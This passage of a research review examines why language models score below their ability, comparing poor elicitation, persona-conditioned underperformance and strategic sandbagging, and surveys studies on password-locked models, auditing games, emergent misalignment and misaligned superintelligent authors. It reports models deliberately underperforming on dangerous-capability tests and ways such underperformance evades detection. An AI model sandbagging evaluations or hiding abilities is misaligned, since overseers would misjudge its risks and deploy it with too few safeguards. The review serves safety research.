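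Su and colleagues come closest to separating incompetence from malice, since incorrect advice mainly lowered their models' test scores, while the evil character mainly made them malicious. But their incorrect advice came from Wang and colleagues, who found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice made it broadly misaligned. Model size may be one reason for the difference, since Su and colleagues' models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters. However, Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model also became misaligned after training on bad advice, so differences in the data, training or grading probably matter too.

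Another of Su and colleagues' experiments gives some evidence that unreliability can lead to harm. They trained models to play a "hallucinating" assistant that confidently makes things up, then gave them harmful requests worded to suit that character. After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave usable harmful instructions in 72 per cent of cases, up from none. For the evil character, the rate rose from 1 to 76 per cent. However, the training prompt for the hallucinating assistant specified "a disregard for truth", which is closer to bad character than to low skill. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, and this comparison had no control model trained on ordinary answers.

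The other studies provide less evidence about skill. Wang and colleagues' main experiments did not compare general ability before and after training, though the insecure-code model gave fewer incorrect answers than the models trained on bad advice. Weckauff and colleagues measured harmfulness and self-description rather than ability. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually prevented both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. The two problems may share a cause, or prolonged training may damage alignment and truthfulness separately.

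### Reversing the change

A model's character can recover quickly after this kind of training. Wang and colleagues started with the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 training steps. They give the number of secure examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5 per cent.

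Such a quick recovery supports the idea of selecting among existing personas, but it is evidence about the recovery of character rather than skill.

The model retrained on health advice recovered its broad character almost fully, but its code did not recover as well. At the end of retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. The remaining insecure code may be a habit tied to programming requests, which health advice would do little to change, rather than a sign that the model still estimated its author to be unskilled.

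## What persona-dependent performance means for sandbagging

An evaluation measures only displayed performance, which is how well the model answered the evaluator's prompts. But the people who use the score usually want to know about latent capability. AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model can do much more than its score suggests, they may release it with too few safeguards.

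*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as having a capability it doesn't exhibit. For example, if an expert persona raises a model's score, the earlier score understated what the model can do.

### Three causes of a low score

A model can score below its latent capability because of poor elicitation, where a flaw in the evaluator's set-up, such as a confusing format or a missing tool, keeps it from showing its full ability. It can also score lower because of persona-conditioned underperformance, where it writes as a less skilled author than it could. In strategic sandbagging, the model or its developer lowers the score on purpose to influence what the evaluator concludes.

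In terms of the author variable, persona-conditioned underperformance comes from a low estimate of the author's competence. A sandbagging model is more like a competent author who wants to look incompetent, so the difference is in the author's character. If a developer trained the model to hide an ability, though, the motive is the developer's, and the model's character may have nothing to do with the underperformance.

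The table gives the predictions for each cause, with lack of ability added for comparison.

| Cause of the low score | Pattern of errors | If a high score becomes costly | With signs that the author is skilled | After light fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | Clustered around the obstacle | No change | Little change | Score rises |
| Persona-conditioned underperformance | Like a less skilled author's, with more on hard questions | No change | Score rises | Score rises |
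| Strategic sandbagging | Anything from odd patterns to a close imitation of a weaker model | Score falls | Little change, unless the model's goal also changes | Score rises, unless the model resists |
| Lack of ability | Mostly on hard questions | No change | Little change | Little change |

The clearest way to distinguish sandbagging from other causes of poor performance is to change the model's incentives. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, a hidden goal and a set of ordinary data-analysis questions. It never underperformed when it was just asked to answer them. When a note said that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign of danger, the model underperformed on 43 per cent of the questions. In most of the other cases, it expressed doubt about the note in its written reasoning. Haroen and colleagues then trained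 the model on invented documents that made the note more believable, and the figure rose to 96 per cent.

Changing the incentives therefore reveals sandbagging only if the model treats the change as real. If the score stays the same, the model may not be sandbagging, or it may still be sandbagging because it treats the change as a trick.

### Telling a model to underperform

In early experiments on sandbagging, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) used prompts and fine-tuning to make models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless tests. They also reported that models could aim for a chosen score or imitate a weaker model.

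Newer models don't reliably hit a chosen score when asked to. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked models to answer multiple-choice reasoning questions at a given fraction of their normal ability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 |
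| 80% of normal | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 60% of normal | 98.0 | 91.6 |
| 40% of normal | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| 20% of normal (30% for Gemini) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both models ignored or nearly ignored the mild requests, then scored far lower than asked on the stronger ones. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. Unless refusals account for the scores of 1.2 per cent, the models must have worked out the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss. A score well below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a model that scores above chance may still be hiding some of what it knows.

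In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B also fell below chance when the prompt told it to underperform. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge dropped from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Adding a line to the prompt that suggested the model was in real use recovered 83 per cent of the loss.

Activation steering recovered at most 25 per cent. Strengthening a feature linked to the best performance had no significant effect, while strengthening one linked to Japanese emoticons recovered about 21 per cent. If the instruction had worked by lowering the model's estimate of the author's skill, one might expect the performance feature to help more than the emoticon one. But the labels on these features are rough guesses, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

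Smaller models behaved differently. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three of them 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, with several kinds of instruction. The table shows average accuracy over the four subjects, calculated from Cacioli's results. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Act as a struggling student | Deliberately underperform | Choose the least likely answer |
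|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 38.6 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 5.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.0 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 5.0 |

The student persona hardly mattered, which matches the results for simulated schoolchildren. The instruction to underperform also had little effect on Qwen and Phi, although they could avoid right answers when told exactly what to do. Only Llama scored much lower with that instruction.

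Llama did this largely by favouring certain answer positions. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, April 2026), reordered each question's options. Llama chose the option in fifth place 51.2 per cent of the time before the reordering and 49.9 per cent after it. It got 72.1 per cent of questions right when the correct answer was in fifth place and 4.3 per cent when it was in first place. A weaker test-taker's accuracy would depend much more on how hard the questions were than on where the correct answers were.

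Under Cacioli's planned test, Llama had to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions to count as following positions. It did so on 37.3 per cent, so the test was inconclusive, and the remaining evidence is the stability of the overall shares. Only one of the three models, a small one, followed the instruction.

Training controls the score much more finely than a prompt does. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the answers of a weaker one, they could set its score on the reasoning questions to within 1.9 points of a target. But even when its accuracy matched the weaker model's, it missed more easy questions and fewer hard ones. Its most common letter also had a share of 46 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the weaker model's. At the lowest scores, up to 97 per cent of its new errors fell on a single letter.

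The errors looked more natural when the task was to call software tools, and human raters who sorted the reasoning errors by type found the same mix in both models. Gan and colleagues also found that someone who knows about the letter check can defeat it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that sandbagging on selected questions left unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, but sandbagging uniformly across a test largely did not. Strange errors are therefore a reason to distrust a score, but a model may still be sandbagging when its errors look ordinary.

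### What fine-tuning recovers

To study hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance of these "password-locked" models by fine-tuning them without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example contains less information. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

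One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so it must already have had the ability. This supports the prediction that better performance stays recoverable, since password-locking is a fairly close artificial version of persona-conditioned underperformance. But the training preserved the ability by continuing to reward good answers whenever the password was present. Flawed training data without a password might do more lasting damage to the ability.

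Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. Answers from a mediocre model restored only part of the performance, however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. This happened with the mathematics version because it imitated a very weak model.

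The lock was also easy to undo partly because the researchers had added it late. In a toy task, small networks that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locked ones do.

### The auditing games

Evaluators don't normally know whether a model is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could tell. A red team from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models, and a blue team from the Institute had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tests. A researcher from the AI company Anthropic advised the project.

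The red team had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform by imitating a weaker model. Cedar did so on many tests, and Oak only on a set of computer security puzzles. The other three models were benign, though two had odd behaviors, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar. In the second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

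Reading the models' answers was little help. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but did find suspicious behaviour in Yew, a benign model. Yew was a copy, with extra layers that did nothing, of the small model the team used as a trustworthy comparison. The team expected Yew to be more capable because it looked larger, so its ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate.

Trying different prompts also misled the team. Benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes after prompts with no obvious connection to the task. So in the persona test in the table, a higher score after a new prompt doesn't show why the earlier score was low.

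Linear probes for deception did better. The blue team fitted them on statements by honest and dishonest characters, and the probes gave higher readings than normal for Cedar on many tests. A model that was only simulating a less skilled author probably wouldn't set them off, so they might help distinguish sandbagging from persona-conditioned underperformance. However, they also responded to harmless habits in other models and missed Oak's sandbagging, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

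Fine-tuning a model on one correct demonstration of the test task was the most useful method. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the researchers tried it on Oak's puzzles only after the game because the blue team had run out of time. Demonstrations from other tests usually helped with Cedar but not with Oak.

Benign models also sometimes improved, in one case by 10 percentage points on hard science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers look into training models on correct demonstrations of the test task, which would deal with both sandbagging and poor elicitation.

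The results come from ten models, five of them in a practice game, and a single blue team. The red team had also trained the underperformance directly into the models. A model that instead had to reason about whether to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist retraining.

Cedar is also evidence that a network can learn to write as a generally weaker author, though in this case it took deliberate training. The red team hadn't trained it on any of the tests in the game, yet its lower skill carried over to many of them. Asked to count musical instruments, it made a muddled list much like the small model's and got the wrong total, but it gave the right total when the red team unlocked it.

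### Does simulating a weak author give a model the means to sandbag?

To predict a beginner's work, a language model must predict the beginner's mistakes. Any model that can do this arguably already has the ability to sandbag and would need only a reason to do so.

A model needs no special mechanism to perform below its ability. Maia-2 still represented the threats on the chessboard when it made a weak player's blunders, and subtracting Karvonen's skill vector made another chess model play far worse while its moves stayed legal. Cedar's mistakes looked natural enough to fool a team of specialists. So an evaluator can't conclude that a model lacks an ability just because its mistakes are believable.

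But the argument assumes that a model can lower its competence at will, and the evidence for that is weak. Assistants told to answer like a typical fifth-grader still got over 95 per cent of the reading questions right, an example of the competence paradox. Claude and Gemini missed the target scores that Gan and colleagues set, and Llama-3-8B resorted to choosing answers by their position. The convincing imitations of weaker performance came from models that people had retrained. For now, the argument applies better to a developer who wants to hide an ability than to a model acting alone.

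These failures are only partly reassuring, because sandbagging can be much easier than simulating a pupil, which requires making the mistakes a real pupil would make. A sandbagging model only needs to score below some threshold. Llama's 26 per cent could pass for a weak model's score if nobody looked at which answer letters it chose. The ability to underperform also varies with the task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an intention to underperform but then wrote correct code.

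Even a model with perfect control over its score might have no reason to lower it. In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that van der Weij and colleagues instructed their model to answer wrongly. In another experiment it describes, the model worked out for itself that it should underperform, but the researchers still gave it a reason to. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and said that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

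Haroen and colleagues looked for models that would behave strategically without such a goal. They tested 13 open reasoning models by threatening them with consequences such as being restricted or taken out of service. None of the models behaved well just because it thought someone was watching. They mostly either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved while knowing that they were being tested. The tests didn't measure sandbagging or include closed models such as Claude, so they don't show that no model has a motive to sandbag.

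### What an evaluator can conclude from a low score

Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a four-option test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and its developer adds safeguards to any model that can reach 60 per cent. The errors look ordinary. They are more common on hard questions, and the model doesn't favour any answer letter. The evaluator starts with the probabilities in the second column of the table, which are invented for this example.

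The evaluator then fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few correct answers to similar questions, and the copy scores 68 per cent. Assume that such a large rise has a 5 per cent chance if the model lacked the ability and a 90 per cent chance under each of the other explanations. Next, the evaluator gives the original model the same questions as ordinary practice, without mentioning danger, and it scores 40 per cent again. Assume that this result has a 40 per cent chance if the model is sandbagging, since it might not believe the new description, and a 95 per cent chance otherwise.

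| Explanation | At the start (%) | After the rise to 68 (%) | After the practice test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | 70 | 11 | 13 |
| Poor elicitation | 15 | 44 | 48 |
| Persona-conditioned underperformance | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Strategic sandbagging | 5 | 15 | 7 |

The evaluator can conclude that the model needs the safeguards, because a few examples raised its score above 60 per cent and a user with access to the weights could do the same, whatever the reason for the first score. The probability that the model was sandbagging is only 7 per cent, too low to conclude that it was. A score that reliably fell whenever a high score had bad consequences would be better evidence of sandbagging.

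If the fine-tuned copy had stayed at 40 per cent, the probability that the model lacked the ability would have risen from 70 to 96 per cent. This assumes a sandbagging model would respond to the training nine times out of ten. If it responded only half the time, the probability that the model lacked the ability would be 93 per cent, and the probability of sandbagging would be between 3 and 4 per cent, not much lower than at the start.

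## Whether competence and good values stay tied together

Strategic sandbagging takes both skill and an intention to mislead. Evaluators would have less to fear from it if training a model to do good work also tended to give it good intentions. There is a hopeful argument that it does, which rests on four premises:

1. Skilled authors and conscientious authors lie close together in the model's persona space, the range of characters it can simulate.
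2. Training for good work makes the model simulate more skilled authors, and so more conscientious ones.
3. The assistant then behaves conscientiously in situations that the training didn't cover.
4. All this stays true as models become more skilled than any human author.

Studies of how models represent characters test whether skill and conscientiousness lie close together in those representations. The fine-tuning experiments provide evidence on whether training changes the apparent author and whether the change carries over to new situations. In most of them, training on bad work produced bad character. When Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned model on secure code, though, its good character quickly returned. That model had been well behaved before, so the retraining may only have returned it to a persona that OpenAI had already trained.

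### Where the assistant lies among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the persona space of three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the model's activations over its answers in each role and ran principal component analysis on these averages. This method finds the direction along which the roles differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on.

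The most important component was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits towards the other. The ordinary assistant lay only 3 per cent of the way in from the professional end, but was much nearer the middle on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles. This axis points in roughly the same direction as the most important component.

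Some of the map fits the hopeful argument. In Llama, the roles least like the assistant included both the fool and the procrastinator, who do poor work, and the narcissist and the zealot. When Lu and colleagues mapped traits instead of roles, "conscientious" and "methodical" lay at the opposite end from "flippant" and "bitter". But poets and pirates are also far from the assistant, and they are neither incompetent nor wicked, so two roles can both be far from the assistant without resembling each other.

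Post-training might have created this pattern, since developers train the assistant to be both capable and kind. To check, Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The models wrote more about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Pre-training had therefore already linked professional roles with kindness. But a consultant can be bad at the job, and these completions don't show whether adding the axis improved the base models' work.

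Other components suggest that skill and good intentions can vary separately. In Qwen, the amateur and the procrastinator lie at one end of the second component, while the third runs from caregivers, counsellors and healers to hackers, spies and saboteurs. The two components are perpendicular, so Qwen can represent a shift from healer to saboteur without moving towards the amateur. Llama's third component has altruists and idealists at one end and mathematicians, robots and viruses at the other, which if anything puts technical skill opposite kindness. Lu and colleagues interpreted the components from the roles at their ends, and they are tentative about all their interpretations except that of the first component.

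A model may also tie traits together more tightly than they are tied in people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes. They estimated that real people's answers varied along about 14 independent dimensions, but that seven of the models' answers varied along only 5 to 7. The eighth model's answers varied along 22, but few of them resembled any real person's. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure skill, but a model that compresses personality this much might well merge skill with conscientiousness, or it might merge cleverness with villainy.

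### Restoring the assistant's character

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects harmful behaviour. They used 1,100 prompts that told the models to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given the request alone.

They then applied activation capping, which raises any activation along the axis that falls below a set minimum. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

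If the assistant's end of the axis represented both skill and good character, capping might also raise the test scores. A few settings did raise them slightly. But the models took these tests as the ordinary assistant, so capping had little room to improve their scores. This may also be why expert personas do so little for assistants. A more informative test would give the mathematics problems to a model playing one of the harmful characters, with and without the cap. If skill and character were tied together, the model should do badly without the cap and better with it.

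A persona can also be far from the assistant without having bad character. Angels and demons lie about equally far along the axis, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing a demon.

### Personality and test scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, altered models' personalities and measured the effect on performance. They varied the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. For each trait, they found neurons (single units in the network) that were more active when the trait was high, and others that were more active when it was low. They then strengthened one group and suppressed the other while the model answered questions from six benchmarks. The table compares the high and low settings of each trait, averaged over models and benchmarks.

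| Trait | Score at high setting minus score at low setting (points) | Comparisons that agree with the average direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.2 | 90.5 |
| Extraversion | +10.4 | 90.5 |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 | 73.8 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 | 88.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | 57.1 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness are the traits closest to good values, and models performed better with more of each. This supports the hopeful argument, but openness and extraversion had larger effects, and neither is closely related to good values.

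The differences in the table also don't show how the altered models compared with unaltered ones. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised the average score for following explicit instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten also lowered the average score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points. So the models reasoned worse than the originals whether they were made more or less conscientious. Altering the neurons probably did some general damage, and the high settings may simply have done less of it. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the loss is unrelated to personality.

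The effects may not extend to larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and school mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and almost disappeared at 14 billion.

Chen and colleagues also report that the effects went in the direction human psychology predicts in 14 of 19 comparisons. Among humans, for example, people who score high on openness tend to do better on intelligence tests. For agreeableness, however, the prediction was only that the effect would depend on the task, so the agreement is little evidence of whether kindness and skill go together.

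### Changing one without the other

Prompts can change a model's apparent values without making it more skilled. Hu and colleagues tested their "safety monitor" persona on JailbreakBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests paired with attempts to bypass its safeguards. The persona raised the refusal rate by 17.7 percentage points, from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, and its shortest version raised it by 8.9 points. Expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU.

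These results come from different personas, so they don't show a single prompt improving values while reducing skill. In models with more training in following system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), the safety persona increased refusals more and the expert personas reduced accuracy more. Both effects may be larger just because these models respond more strongly to any persona.

Hu and colleagues' two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions are harder to reconcile with the hopeful argument, because they refused none of the harmful requests, whichever persona they had. Hu and colleagues think this training erased the original models' safety training because the data was full of reasoning, code and science but had no examples of refusal. A skilled author would write worked solutions like these, so if training on them selected good character, the refusals should have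 survived. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, and refusing is only one part of good character.

The most dangerous combination would be a malicious persona that keeps its skill. Most of the misaligned models in the fine-tuning experiments kept their test scores, which is evidence against a strong tie between competence and good values. But the tests mostly consisted of school and university questions, and a malicious character might be worse at tasks that need long planning or close cooperation.

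A fall in the scores would have been harder to interpret, because a malicious character may give wrong answers on purpose. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using tasks that the character has its own reasons to do well, such as solving a puzzle to win a prize. The same model would play four authors, one for each combination of skilled or unskilled and kind or malicious. If skill and character are tied together, the skilled malicious author should do worse than the skilled kind one, even though the prompts describe them as equally skilled.

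### Work beyond any human's skill

The hopeful argument relies on what human authors are like. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes what could go wrong when a user asks for work that no human could produce, using the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game most likely came from two brilliant human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a model that predicts text may attribute extremely good work to an AI system, which may not share human values.

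The argument treats a prompt as an observation. If a user asks for a complete solution to a famous unsolved problem, the model predicts what such a document would contain if it existed, which depends on who would have written it. The relative odds of two possible authors are:

P(AI | work) / P(human | work) = [P(AI) × P(work | AI)] / [P(human) × P(work | human)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) already exists and would produce whatever document the user asks for. If humans had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the document, the probability that the misaligned AI wrote it is about 1 per cent. If humans had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. The better the work a user asks for, the more the model's estimate of the author shifts from a skilled human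 to an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous even if the predicting model isn't superintelligent. The model only has to know that superintelligent systems might exist and might try to manipulate people. They compare such a model to a human researcher who does their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The model must still work as a predictor after post-training, which Hubinger and colleagues consider plausible but uncertain. It must also treat AI systems as possible authors of the text. Current assistants may meet this condition from the start, because post-training teaches the model that the assistant is an AI, but which kind of AI remains uncertain. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and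 the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI risk.

Misaligned AI systems must also be fairly likely compared with aligned ones. If the model in the example treated an aligned superintelligence as nine times as likely as a misaligned one, and both as equally likely to write the document, it would give the misaligned one only about a 10 per cent chance of being the author. Developers may have some control over this ratio. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. The resulting assistants behaved worse with more text about misaligned AI and better with more text about well-behaved AI.

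Finally, the imitation has to be good enough to do harm. No training text comes from a superintelligence, so a model may base its imitation of one on fictional villains, whose bad intentions are easy to recognise. But more capable models may imitate a superintelligence more convincingly.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, most of which make a human author more likely. A user could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, which makes advanced AI less likely. But if the description is less probable than a superintelligence that has faked the evidence for it, the model should infer the superintelligence. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but some would probably get through, and an AI could also persuade humans to write what it wants. Users could break a problem into small parts that humans might plausibly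 solve. They couldn't safely feed the answers back into the model, though, because years of research appearing overnight would again make an AI author more likely.

Another solution is to ask for work no better than the model can produce. Hubinger and colleagues recommend this because asking for more makes the model more likely to infer that the author is an AI, without improving the result. They think careful prompting might bring out the abilities of the best human groups, but nothing beyond the reach of any human society. If they are right, skill and good values could stay tied together for ordinary work but not for superhuman work.

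### Learning from success alone

Training can also raise a model's skill without changing its estimate of the author. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on code the model wrote. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. The reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeds, regardless of who would have written the solution.

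In the mixture formula, training can improve the model's work in two ways. It can change P(s, i | context), the weights on different types of author, so that the model writes as a skilled author more often. Or it can change P(next text | s, i, context), so that the model does better work whichever author it simulates. The hopeful argument applies only to the first kind of change, because a better method for solving equations can help an honest author and a dishonest one equally.

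Suppose skilled authors solve 40 per cent of a set of problems and unskilled authors solve 10 per cent. A base model that gives them equal weight will solve 25 per cent. Shifting all the weight to the skilled authors raises this to 40 per cent. If reinforcement learning raises it to 90 per cent, the remaining 50 percentage points must come from somewhere else, such as methods none of these authors used.

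Networks can become skilled without imitating any author. Marks and colleagues note that networks with random starting weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to learn from.

It is less clear how much language models learn this way. Many developers think post-training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. One team found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in their pre-training text, which suggests that post-training adds little. Donoway and colleagues (2025), however, found that small pre-trained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

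Reinforcement learning can also make character worse if the model's work is poorly checked. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models misbehave mainly because of badly designed rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and that character training hasn't fixed this in practice. The essay attributes the misbehaviour to habits and motivated reasoning rather than a consistent hidden goal. The persona selection model could also explain it. On that account, rewarding work that only looks good is evidence for an author who cuts corners, so training for apparent skill would select for bad character.

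### How much of a model's behaviour the persona explains

If the assistant persona explains all of a model's behaviour, developers can make the model safe by giving that persona good values. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona does explain all of it, and they describe a range of views. The operating system view, as they call it, is that the network only runs a simulation, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters in it. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster that people draw with a friendly mask, is at the other extreme. It holds that the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only to achieve them.

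Other views lie in between. Another persona may be playing the assistant, like an actor with private aims. Or the network may be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, though the assistant has no plan to do so. On the router view, training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch personas until one held the user's attention, even if no persona had that aim.

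On the router view, a model can hide information by changing the author's competence rather than the author's character. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so no persona lies, but the system still misleads the user. A developer who checked only the personas' honesty would miss this.

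Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the persona to explain most of a model's behaviour. First, if post-training adds few new abilities, the model's goal-directed behaviour must come largely from the characters it learned in pre-training. Second, the model can already simulate people pursuing goals, so adapting one of those characters is probably easier than building a new source of goals.

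Their observations are mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. A network with its own goals might have behaved more consistently outside a chat. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss in which one result led to a probability problem and the other to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote the first result 88 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually treated the two results as about equally likely.

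The assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired those preferences. On the operating system view, the assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters the model simulates.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, favours the persona explanation. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, he currently guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models operates through personas.

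Larger amounts of reinforcement learning could change this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recalls his early 2024 estimates of the chance of catastrophe from three causes. He gave 5 to 10 per cent for misalignment from scaling up pre-training alone, 10 to 15 per cent for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20 to 25 per cent for large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, which could select misaligned agents. A commenter replied that such training would make models pursue goals more single-mindedly, but probably not enough to overcome the good character they start with and the safeguards that developers add.

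Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona. But developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and the persona selection model seemed to them to predict behaviour no worse afterwards. A more direct test would be to train a model with reinforcement learning for a long time and regularly measure its success rate, its position on the Assistant Axis and its behaviour on unrelated moral questions. If its success rate kept rising after the other two measures stopped changing, the later gains in skill probably didn't come from simulating a better author.
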